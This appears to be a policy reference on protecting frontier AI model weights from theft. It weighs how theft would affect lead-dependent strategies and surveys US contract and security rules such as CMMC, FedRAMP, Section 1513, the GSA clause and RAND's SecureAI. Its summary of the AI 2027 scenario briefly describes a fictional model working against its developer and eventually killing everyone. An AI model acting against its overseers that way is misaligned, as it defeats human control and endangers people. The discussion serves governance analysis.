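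In the model, an 18-month lead, the middle of Aschenbrenner's range, has only a 17 per cent chance of lasting in full at the higher hazard and about a 70 per cent chance at the lower. His plan also depends on security holding just as the leader reaches the most valuable model, when a state has the most reason to attack. He expects AI to be the top priority of every intelligence service by then.

Aschenbrenner's record as a forecaster is mixed. In June 2024 he predicted that American developers would leak the most important breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that developers who kept their secrets would by default be years ahead. The American lead is now about seven months, which is less than his plan needs. The secrets could have leaked, but Chinese researchers could also have distilled American models and thought of many things themselves. IFP's figure of 13 months suggests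 that "years" was too optimistic in any case. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a different plan that also needs a lead. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. This offer works only while the coalition has AI that other countries lack. A state that has stolen the model weights has less reason to join, because it needs the coalition's AI less and is less threatened by its military.

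Amodei wrote again about the coalition in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants coalition members to share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, and set binding security standards for developers' weights. Three years is a long time to keep weights secret, and even at the lower hazard in the model, a three-year lead has only about an even chance of lasting in full.

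Anthropic takes much the same view as its chief executive, arguing that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that the company takes such claims on faith. Nobody has shown that a lead of three years, or any other length, would be decisive.

### Using a lead to slow down

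In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment research. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, coordinating among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

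Bauschard reports that Amodei says developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei's company, Anthropic, estimates that lead at six to nine months, so a slowdown of a year or two would require either China's cooperation or a larger lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists stronger protection against model theft among the measures he supports, along with chip controls and action against unauthorized distillation.

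In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete halt and wants to keep export controls, but he adds speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the improvement of their successors. His plan makes theft more damaging because the limits wouldn't bind a rival that stole one of those systems. A developer that loses its weights while running at full speed can at least try to pull ahead again, but one that has promised to slow down must either break that promise or stay level with the rival.

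ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shrink the lead less than people expect. Chinese developers learn from American ones, so they would slow down somewhat too. Each step in ability also takes several times as much computing power as the last. By IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, so each halving of the advantage shortens the lead by a little over three months. American developers could therefore give up half their computing power and still be about ten months ahead, before accounting for distillation.

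The article also considers holding finished models back for longer safety testing. If developers held each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would get fresh material to distil six months later, and the real gap might stay the same or grow.

That argument depends on the unreleased weights staying secret. A six-month delay meant to keep the model from distillers also gives thieves six more months to steal it, while it is further ahead of anything public. The chance of a theft during the delay is 45 per cent at the higher modelled hazard rate and 11 per cent at the lower one.

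### A national project and a fictional theft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, describes a more ambitious use of a lead in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). In one of the paper's four scenarios, the US government would run a national project to build superintelligence first, then use its advantage to control dangerous AI development elsewhere. Barnett and Scher don't recommend this because they think it would risk losing control of the AI and could lead to war.

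Theft could defeat the project at any point until the United States had stopped its rivals' programmes. After a theft, two governments would be racing to build something that neither knew how to control, and the project's own research would have helped the rival enter the race.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, an AI that an American company uses to speed up its research. Before the theft, the Chinese effort is about six months behind. Later, the company finds signs that its newest model may be working against it, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. By then China is only about two months behind, so members fear that even a short delay would give up the lead.

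In one ending they keep racing, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other they slow down, after the government gives the company much of its American competitors' computing power. The scenario is fiction, and its numbers are assumptions. But it illustrates a risk that the expected-lead model leaves out. People who believe they have no time may skip a safety check even when they have enough time for it.

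### Plans that need less of a lead

Some strategies would work even if the leading states had models of about the same ability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose one that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres.

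This kind of deterrence depends on rivals knowing roughly what the other side is building and being able to reach it, so a completely sealed American project could weaken it. But the proposal also calls for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, which requires developers to protect their weights. Deterrence might therefore call for security that reliably stops criminals and smaller states without making a project invisible to a great power. That is a strange specification, because great powers and smaller states often exploit the same vulnerabilities.

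Stealing a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them. Amodei, who opposes a ban on open models, calls those without dangerous abilities a public good, according to Hindustan Times. A developer that planned to publish would mainly need security before release, while it tested whether the model was safe to publish. A government that relied on open release couldn't also rely on having a better model than everyone else for years.

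An international halt, which MIRI's paper favors over the other scenarios, doesn't rely on a lead. Theft would still matter, because existing weights would give a country that wanted to cheat a good starting point. The parties would therefore have to guard or destroy them. Controls on chips would probably matter more, since further training takes many chips, and chips are easier to count than files.

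| Plan | What it uses a lead for | Lead it needs | What stealing the weights would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's race with a margin | Time for safety work; military advantage | One to two years | Could end the margin just before an intelligence explosion |
| Amodei's coalition of democracies | Military superiority; a bargain with other countries | Long enough to build and expand the coalition | Weakens both the threat and the offer |
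| Amodei's slower pace | Safety research without falling behind | At least as long as the slowdown | Forces a choice between racing and staying level |
| US national project | Reaching superintelligence first and stopping rivals | Until it has stopped the rivals | Creates a second project near the finish |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Nothing essential | None over other great powers | Could arm terrorists and smaller states |
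| Open release | Nothing after publication | None | Matters only before publication |
| International halt | Nothing | None | Gives a cheat a starting point |

President Trump rejects Amodei's slowdown but also wants to stay ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government with that view still has reason to care about theft, though it would use its lead to win rather than to do safety work.

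The US government might also find theft easier to deal with than other threats to the lead. NDTV reports that the US has to be careful with measures against China because China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries. But an American developer can secure its own model weights without a foreign government's cooperation, and China can hardly object in public to measures that prevent theft.

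### Whether a secure lead invites attack

China might object in less public ways. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on what Beijing might do if it believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the American lead became durable.

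Better security could increase the risk of an attack. A state that can copy a rival's model has less reason to bomb the data centre where it runs. If it can no longer copy the model, it may have to choose between accepting its position and resorting to violence. This could happen even if China is neither irrational nor unusually aggressive, which complicates the view that security is purely defensive.

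Still, most thieves stopped by better security wouldn't attack instead. Stealing a file carries little risk, and the victim may never find out. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war that destroys the attacker, so a government would need to be far more frightened to attack than to send a spy. Better security would probably prevent many thefts for each attack it encouraged, though one attack could do more harm than all of those thefts together.

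Leaving the weights exposed wouldn't reliably calm a rival either. China couldn't be sure of stealing the decisive model in time, so it might still fear being left behind. Other countries could steal the weights as well. Aschenbrenner also mentions Russia, Iran and North Korea, and a world in which all of them had the most capable models doesn't sound stable.

A rival should worry less if the leader says its lead is for a slowdown than if it says the lead is for military superiority. Amodei supports both, and Beijing has no good way to tell which one the lead will serve. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the call to slow down as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook".

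*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, makes a related criticism of *Situational Awareness*: that Aschenbrenner is too pessimistic about international cooperation and too optimistic that the race wouldn't end in nuclear war. Someone who made both mistakes would naturally prefer to race. The essay also faults him for not seriously considering a pause.

IFP suggests working on security and diplomacy together. It recommends that government agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. It also recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. This could reassure Beijing about how Americans intend to use their lead without giving China the weights. The approach might not work, but it addresses a rival's fears about the lead, which seem to be the source of the danger.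 The risk of provocation is a stronger argument against seeking a decisive advantage than against protecting a modest one.

### Secrecy, power and outside scrutiny

A developer with a secure lead also has power that outsiders can't match, and perhaps can't even see, for as long as the lead lasts. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named excessive concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two major risks, along with losing control of AI systems. Kumari adds that countries outside the contest between the United States and China may have little say over how either uses AI.

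Theft of the weights would end the developer's monopoly, but it's a poor check on power. The weights would go to whoever had the best spies, and neither the public nor the courts would gain any control over what the developer did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that each needs checks on the other. If so, somebody has to design those checks, because weak security against foreign intelligence services won't provide them.

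The harder part of the objection is the loss of scrutiny. Outside researchers find problems that a company misses or prefers not to disclose, and they can't examine a model they don't know exists. Arnold (2025) takes this concern seriously in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He is a political scientist who has written at length about the harm of excessive government secrecy, yet he wants the government to treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. He would require only minimal disclosure for low-risk models. For intermediate-risk models, he would require transparency and safety evaluations but keep the weights and most sensitive methods secret.

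A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still publish how the model behaves in tests, report accidents and describe its safeguards. The evaluators that Amodei proposes would have access much like an employee's, examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents.

Giving more people access gives spies more people to recruit, but evaluators could do much of their work through SL3's output-limited interfaces. Those who need to study a model's internals could use the isolated room.

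It would be harder to protect insights while allowing scrutiny. An evaluator who could follow a safety problem across the whole company would have the kind of access that strict compartments are meant to prevent. A developer could make exceptions for a few thoroughly vetted evaluators, but the public would then have to trust people who can't explain everything they know.

The objection is therefore stronger against treating a whole research programme as a state secret than against securing the model weights. A plan that needs a two-year lead would probably need both, because a rival with the right insights and enough chips could catch up without stealing the weights.

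## What federal contract rules already require of AI developers

No federal contract rule yet requires a frontier developer to protect every copy of its weights against a particular class of attacker. Several rules require good security for other assets, such as Pentagon documents or an agency's data in the cloud, and a developer that follows them may also protect some copies of its weights. How much a rule helps depends on who must follow it, which asset it protects, which attackers it is meant to stop and who checks compliance.

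### Rules for defence contractors

The Pentagon buys AI mostly under the same rules as everything else. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) describes AI contracting as an area where existing defence rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export controls and supply chains converge. It also lists questions that contracting officers now ask about AI products, including how the contractor will protect training data and outputs, but none of the questions is about model weights.

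The main cybersecurity requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, which lists what a company must do to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) on its own computers. CUI is unclassified information that a law or government policy still protects, such as technical drawings of a weapon. Defence contracts use the document's second revision, which has 110 requirements. For example, a company must give staff only the access their work needs, require a second proof of identity, keep logs of who did what, and escort visitors.

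A DFARS clause, long numbered 252.204-7012, makes these requirements binding on companies that handle CUI for the Defense Department. It also requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to pass the clause on to any subcontractor that handles the information. The department checks compliance through its certification scheme, CMMC.

| CMMC level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
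|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a contract | 15 basic ones | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The company or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most critical programmes | 24 more, from the companion document SP 800-172 | The Defense Department's own assessors, every three years |

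The department began writing CMMC levels into contracts in November 2025. Under the timetable it set then, outside assessments at Level 2 become a regular condition in November 2026, and Level 3 follows a year later. A company can win a Level 2 contract with 88 points out of 110, as long as it has already met the most important requirements and meets the rest within 180 days.

Level 3 adds measures against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for months. These attackers fall somewhere between OC3 and OC4 on RAND's scale. The company must run a security operations centre around the clock, carry out a penetration test at least once a year, and have staff search for intruders that the alarms have missed.

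Nevo and colleagues list both SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 as parts of SL3. But a company could pass a CMMC Level 3 assessment without any of SL3's limits on copying weights, because the assessors check how it protects CUI.

A developer's base weights usually aren't controlled unclassified information (CUI). The federal definition covers information that the government creates or holds, or that someone else creates or holds on its behalf. It excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and neither got from the government nor produced for it. Weights that a developer trained with its own money and data, for general sale, fall under that exclusion.

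The developer can also decide which part of its network handles CUI, and contractors often keep that part small because a small network costs less to secure and assess. A frontier developer could therefore hold a Level 3 certificate that covers only the few dozen computers its staff use to read Pentagon documents, while its model weights are stored on thousands of machines that no assessor has examined.

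If the department pays for a model trained on CUI, it would have good reason to treat the adapted weights as CUI too, because models can memorize parts of their training data. That would protect the one specialized model but would not change the requirements for the base model.

### Cloud authorizations and the gap behind them

Most agencies use AI as an online service, so FedRAMP applies. The programme sorts cloud services into Low, Moderate and High according to how much harm a breach would do. Mitch and colleagues give law enforcement systems, financial systems and health records as examples of higher-risk systems. Under FedRAMP's 2023 baselines, a Moderate service must meet 323 controls and a High one 410. An outside assessor examines the service, and the provider must keep reporting on its security. A provider whose security slips can lose its authorization, which in effect bars it from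 selling to federal agencies.

The Defense Department has its own impact levels for cloud services:

- Impact Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information.
- Impact Level 4 covers CUI.
- Impact Level 5 covers more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems.
- Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

The department dropped Levels 1 and 3. Impact Levels describe how sensitive the customer's information is and are not equivalent to RAND's similarly numbered security levels. A cloud service at Impact Level 5 is far less secure than SL5 requires.

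In both schemes, the provider draws a boundary around the machines, software and staff that handle the government's information, and the assessor examines what is inside it. Mitch and colleagues point out that this boundary can leave out the internal environments where developers build their models. In 2025 agencies could already use frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude, through government-approved cloud services, so the developers could sell to federal customers without applying the full set of security controls to those environments.

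Suppose a developer trains a model on its research cluster and copies the weights to the part of a cloud company's network that serves the government. An agency sends its questions there, and its data never leave the authorized system, so the agency gets the protection it asked for. But the original weights are still on the research cluster, probably along with intermediate versions saved during training, and a thief can steal them from there.

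In an invented example, thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the government's copy of the weights and a 20 per cent chance of stealing the research copy. If the two risks are independent, the chance that they steal at least one copy is 21.6 per cent. Perfect security for the government's copy would only reduce this to 20 per cent.

The gap also allows tampering. Mitch and colleagues warn that lapses during development could lead to false or misleading outputs in military operations or intelligence analysis. An assessor who checks only the hosted copy might find the server well guarded and miss that somebody altered the model months earlier.

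FedRAMP exists to protect federal information in commercial clouds. No federal information passes through a cluster that only trains models for general sale, so leaving that cluster out isn't really a loophole. Moving the service from Moderate to High wouldn't close the gap, because the research cluster would still be outside the boundary.

### Facility clearances

A company that needs classified information to do its work must first get a facility clearance under the National Industrial Security Program. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most of these clearances, investigates the company's ownership and senior managers, partly to find out whether a foreign government could influence them. Employees who see classified material need personal clearances. The company also has to run an insider-threat programme, get government approval for its classified computer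 systems and accept inspections.

The rules for classified work come closer to RAND's upper levels than any others that bind contractors today, because the government wrote them with foreign intelligence services in mind. Mitch and colleagues note that the government can punish violations by ending a company's clearance, which bars it from classified work, and that an individual who removes classified documents without authority can face criminal charges.

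But the rules apply to the classified information and to the people, rooms and systems that handle it. A developer might have 40 cleared engineers supporting an intelligence agency from one secure office and 3,000 uncleared colleagues working on the same base model elsewhere. The agency would learn very little from the clearance about security outside that office.

The government can't easily fix this by classifying the weights. Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification, applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Weights trained on secret reports for an intelligence agency would probably qualify, but those of a commercial base model normally wouldn't. Arnold's proposal to treat the most dangerous models as state secrets would therefore probably need a new legal basis, or a much closer relationship between the developer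 and the government.

A company can also decline the work. Mitch and colleagues observe that firms may stay out of the clearance system if its demands are too heavy and they don't depend on government contracts. Frontier developers earn most of their money elsewhere, so they are freer to do this than a company that builds only submarines.

### Section 1513 and the defence framework for AI

Congress has ordered one set of rules that explicitly covers model weights. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law. The section requires the Defense Department to create a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires, and then to write that framework into the DFARS and CMMC.

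The framework would apply to companies that the department contracts to develop, deploy, store or host AI. It covers the AI that the department acquires and all its components, including source code, weights, and the methods, algorithms, data and software used in development. It must address risks including data poisoning, tampering and accidental exposure of data. It must focus on highly capable systems that attackers are most likely to want, with strict requirements in line with those for national security systems, which the government uses for military and intelligence work.

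On paper, this answers most of the objections to the older rules. It protects the developer's technology as well as the government's data, it is meant to address serious attackers, and it uses a certification scheme that already has assessors. Whether it closes the gap in cloud sales depends on how "acquired" is interpreted. If the department pays for access to a model on somebody else's servers, a developer could argue that the department has bought a service and hasn't acquired the weights. Even if the weights count, the department would still have to say whether the rule covers only the copy that serves it or every copy the developer keeps. The long list of associated components suggests that Congress wanted a broad reading, but the detailed rules will have to settle this.

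The new requirements may be a long way off, because Section 1513 sets no deadline for putting the framework into effect. It required the department to make a plan with a timetable and to update Congress by 16 June 2026. It's unclear whether the department met that date or how far the framework has progressed. Crowell & Moring note that the department must weigh the benefits of new requirements against slower AI development and deployment, which gives it a reason to choose lighter ones.

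CMMC is a discouraging precedent because it took nearly six years, from a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 until the department finalized it in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, the AI framework would reach contracts in late 2031. It could well be faster, since the department no longer has to build a certification scheme from nothing, but even in half the time it would not reach contracts until the end of 2028.

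The Pentagon can move more quickly on AI when it wants to. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the administration's "unbiased AI" principles into their contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the Pentagon had standard wording for them by October 2026. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a notice that a model's output may break the principles, and the Pentagon treats compliance as a material requirement of the contract. However, asking a company to explain an output is much easier than inspecting its data centres.

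Section 1533 of the same act separately requires the department to set up a team by June 2026 and finish a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). The framework must include security requirements as well as standards for performance, testing and ethical use. This deadline is firm, and the assessment would affect which models the department develops and buys. But the security requirements might only cover whether a model resists malicious prompts, which has little to do with whether someone can steal its weights.

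Congress is still negotiating the NDAA for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, so the act hasn't added any requirements yet. The House and Senate bills contain a few relevant provisions. One, listed in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), would change the DFARS to stop unauthorized disclosure of government data and its use in training commercial models. Another would give grants to small businesses and new entrants seeking CMMC certification. Neither provision would protect a developer's own model weights.

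Two other provisions that Field lists could indirectly affect Section 1513. One would set up a team to clear the backlog of unfinished DFARS cases, which might help an AI security rule be completed. The other would limit which contract clauses apply to commercial products. Frontier models are commercial products, so this could make such a rule harder to apply to them.

The Banks–Gillibrand bill, S. 5601, would give the Pentagon information sooner. The Vanguard USA explains that the bill would cover companies seeking or holding at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to renew their security reports every 90 days and disclose incidents such as espionage or the theft of model weights. The Pentagon would know more about its suppliers' security, though it would have to rely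 mostly on what they report.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The newest binding rule outside the Pentagon is GSAR 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", a clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) issued on 28 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

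GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that it can apply immediately. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule after public comment. The clause binds a company only when the government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data go directly into the model or come out of it. It doesn't cover a contractor that uses a chatbot for its own paperwork.

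Under the clause, the contractor may generally keep, process or send government data only within agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorized services, unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing. The contractor must also separate this data from other customers' data. These rules give some protection to the copy of the weights that serves the agency, since it runs on the same machines as the data.

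The duty to pass requirements down to subcontractors became narrower during drafting. GSA published its first draft in March 2026. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments from 17 June to 4 August on a revised draft, which set separate obligations for the developer of a model and for the companies that operate, integrate or provide it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause applies to subcontractors that do AI work only to the extent that they handle government data.

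Nvidia had lobbied for this. FedScoop quotes Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, as saying that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That principle makes sense for protecting data but not for protecting weights, because the developer usually has the most copies of the weights. If a cloud company hosts the model and the developer never sees an agency's questions, the developer may have few or no duties under the clause.

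The main contractor still has to make its best efforts to vet subcontractors that design or develop the system. According to Legal 500, this vetting concerns their ability to handle government data, and the contractor can document it with statements from the subcontractors and existing material such as FedRAMP documents or audits. The government may also run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. These tests could reveal strange behavior but not who has access to the model's file.

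The reporting duty is also narrower than in the June draft, which would have covered any incident affecting a contractor that handles government data. According to Mondaq, the final clause covers only incidents that affect a model used for the contract and could harm that data. The contractor probably wouldn't have to report a theft of the weights from the research cluster.

The clause is not meant to keep weights secret. It defines several kinds of open model, including those whose weights anyone can download, and exempts fully open ones from some rules on foreign control. It also does not specify any class of attacker.

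### What the White House has asked for

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models and security, EO 14409, contains little about how developers protect their weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the order's classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the director of the NSA can designate it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers to let it use the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

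The process is voluntary. The government would learn from it that a model was capable enough to be worth stealing, but not how well the company that made it was secured against theft.

The Federation of American Scientists criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, and for publishing no criteria for trusted partners. It wants federally funded research centres to carry out the assessments, since these centres don't depend on developers for money. They could also be useful for checking developers' security, because they already have cleared staff and secure buildings.

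Three days after the order, the president issued NSPM-11, a memorandum for military and intelligence agencies. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026), agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change the AI the agencies rely on. They must also test the systems for security and reliability. The memorandum binds agencies directly and will bind companies through the clauses that agencies write.

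These clauses could protect against tampering, but they might make theft easier. The simplest way to stop a developer from switching off a model is to run it on hardware that the government controls. That would put another copy of the weights outside the developer's buildings, and the government would have to guard it at least as well as the developer guards its own.

On 29 September 2026, the president and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor could examine how a company guards its weights, and a good one might find a lot. But the reported terms set no security level for the auditor to check against, and a company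 that fell short wouldn't lose a contract. (An executive order of the same day replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Legal 500 notes. People who draft contract definitions will have to keep up.)

### How the rules compare with the security levels

RAND's security levels include SP 800-171, CMMC Level 3 and the FedRAMP High controls among other requirements, so a developer that met only these standards would fall well short of the level that includes them. The other rules have no official place on RAND's scale.

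The last column of the table is this reference's own interpretation. It gives the security level a developer would come closest to if it applied the rule to every copy of its weights. None of the rules in force requires developers to do this.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it protects | Attacker it should stop | Who checks | Nearest level (own reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 2 | Defence contractors that handle CUI | CUI | None named | The company or an outside assessor | SL2 |
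| CMMC Level 3 | Contractors on the most critical defence programmes | CUI | Advanced persistent threats | Defense Department | SL3, without its controls on copying weights |
| FedRAMP Moderate | Cloud services that agencies use | Federal information in the service | None named | Outside assessor, then the agency | SL2 |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services for the most sensitive unclassified information | Federal information in the service | None named | Outside assessor, then the agency | Between SL2 and SL3 |
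| Impact Level 6 | Cloud services that hold Secret information | Classified information | Foreign intelligence services | Defense Department | Between SL3 and SL4 |
| Facility clearance | Companies with classified contracts | Classified information | Foreign intelligence services | Government inspectors | Between SL3 and SL4 |
| Section 1513 | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, once the rules exist | AI that the Pentagon acquires, including weights | Not yet specified | Probably CMMC assessors | None yet; possibly SL3 or SL4 |
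| GSA clause | Companies that sell language models through GSA contracts | Government data | None named | Contracting officer, mostly from the contractor's own evidence | SL2 at most, through FedRAMP |
| NSPM-11 | Agencies now, and their AI suppliers through later clauses | The agency's use of a working, unaltered model | Suppliers and adversaries that could disable or change it | The agency | None |
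| Order of 2 June 2026 | No developer; taking part is voluntary | Nothing of the developer's; it measures cyber ability | None | NSA | None |
| Accord of 29 September 2026 | No one legally; six companies signed | Depends on each company's internal controls | None named | External auditor | None |

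## How a security level could be written into contracts

The most detailed published design for such a condition is RAND's SecureAI, by Mitch and colleagues. Under it, agencies could use only AI models whose developers hold a federal security authorization. The team presents it as an illustration, alongside a statutory scheme and one run by industry, and doesn't recommend any of the three over the others.

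### SecureAI, step by step

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would first issue a memorandum extending its existing policy on secure software to frontier developers. The council that maintains the FAR would then write a clause requiring every AI system bought under a federal contract to meet the new standards. The General Services Administration would run the scheme through an AI branch of FedRAMP. A board of senior technology officials from the departments that use AI most would set policy and approve authorizations.

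A developer would then go through six steps:

1. The FedRAMP office sets an impact level (low, moderate or high), based on how agencies will use the model and how sensitive their data are.
2. The developer hires an accredited outside assessor to test its security.
3. The developer submits a security plan showing how it meets the controls for its level.
4. The office grants or refuses authorization. If it grants it, agencies can contract for the model.
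5. For as long as the authorization lasts, perhaps two years, the developer scans for vulnerabilities, reports incidents, undergoes audits and has major model updates reassessed.
6. If the developer falls out of compliance, it writes a corrective plan with deadlines. If it doesn't fix the problem, the office can suspend the authorization, which stops new federal work, or revoke it and warn other agencies.

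(In one of their tables, Mitch and colleagues put the plan before the audit. That order makes more sense, since the assessor needs something to check against.)

| Impact level | Example of the government's data | Security the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret data | SL5 |

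The low tier is too vague to put in a contract because it allows anything from SL1 to SL3. The high tier is unworkable for now because no developer can meet it. The Pentagon announced new AI agreements with eight companies in May 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, and any of those companies that handled Secret data would fail the requirement from the first day. A workable version would need deadlines for developers to reach each level.

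The high tier of SecureAI, which requires SL5, may also need somebody else to run it, because it falls mostly outside the scope of FedRAMP and OMB, which would run the rest. FedRAMP deals with unclassified data, and OMB's recent memorandum on "unbiased" AI doesn't apply to national security systems, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) explains.

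Mitch and colleagues expect SecureAI to be quicker than legislation because the acquisition rules already exist. The "unbiased" AI policy gives some support for this, since it went from an OMB memorandum to standard Pentagon wording in about ten months. But that wording was a set of templates, which are easier to issue than a new regulation. *FY 2026 NDAA*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that amending the FAR or DFARS to carry out a defence act can take two to four years or longer. OMB could save time by asking agencies to use standard wording while the FAR council works on the permanent clause.

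### Scaling security to the use or to the thief

Suppose a developer sells its best model to one agency for sorting job applications and to another for analysing intercepted messages. Under SecureAI, the first use requires at most SL3 and the second requires SL5, although both agencies use the same base weights. If the developer sold only to the first agency, it could keep the model at SL3 or below, even if it were the most valuable model in the world. An old model used to translate Secret documents would need SL5, even if anyone could download a better one.

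This arrangement suits the main purpose of Mitch and colleagues, which was to stop anyone from altering a model that the government relies on, because a corrupted model does more harm in a war room than in a personnel office. The case for the highest level depends instead on the model's value to a thief, which doesn't change with the customer.

Section 1513, the defence provision on AI security, is closer to this second approach. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires security "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" of theft or tampering. It doesn't mention RAND's levels, and its top standard, the protection of national security systems, is probably below SL5.

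RAND's statutory design, SAFE-AI, also follows the model and not the customer. Congress would pass a law covering developers whether or not they sell to the government, and a restructured institute in the Commerce Department would enforce it. The developer's tier would depend on how many floating-point operations (the basic calculations a chip performs) it used to train a model:

- Above 10^26, the developer must defend against states, with regular audits and government attack tests.
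- From 10^23 to 10^26, it must meet a baseline set of controls, with yearly audits.
- Below 10^23, it registers its models and certifies its own compliance with the baseline.

SAFE-AI's baseline would roughly match SL3, and its standards for defending against states would aim at SL3 and SL4. Mitch and colleagues still expect it to have the strictest requirements of their designs, because developers couldn't opt out. This seems inconsistent with their table for SecureAI, where the top tier is SL5.

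Training compute is a better guide to a model's value than the sensitivity of an agency's files, but a compute threshold goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take an eighth of that in two years. The new model would fall into the middle tier but be just as dangerous if stolen.

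SAFE-AI's penalties also differ from those of a contract. Mitch and colleagues suggest fines from $100,000 for gaps in documentation to $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day, for systemic failures. They would cap the total at something like 2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach its cap of $400 million after 78 days of daily fines. The institute could also halt training. An agency enforcing a contract can't impose such fines or halt training, and its main threat is to stop buying.

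### Who has proposed which condition

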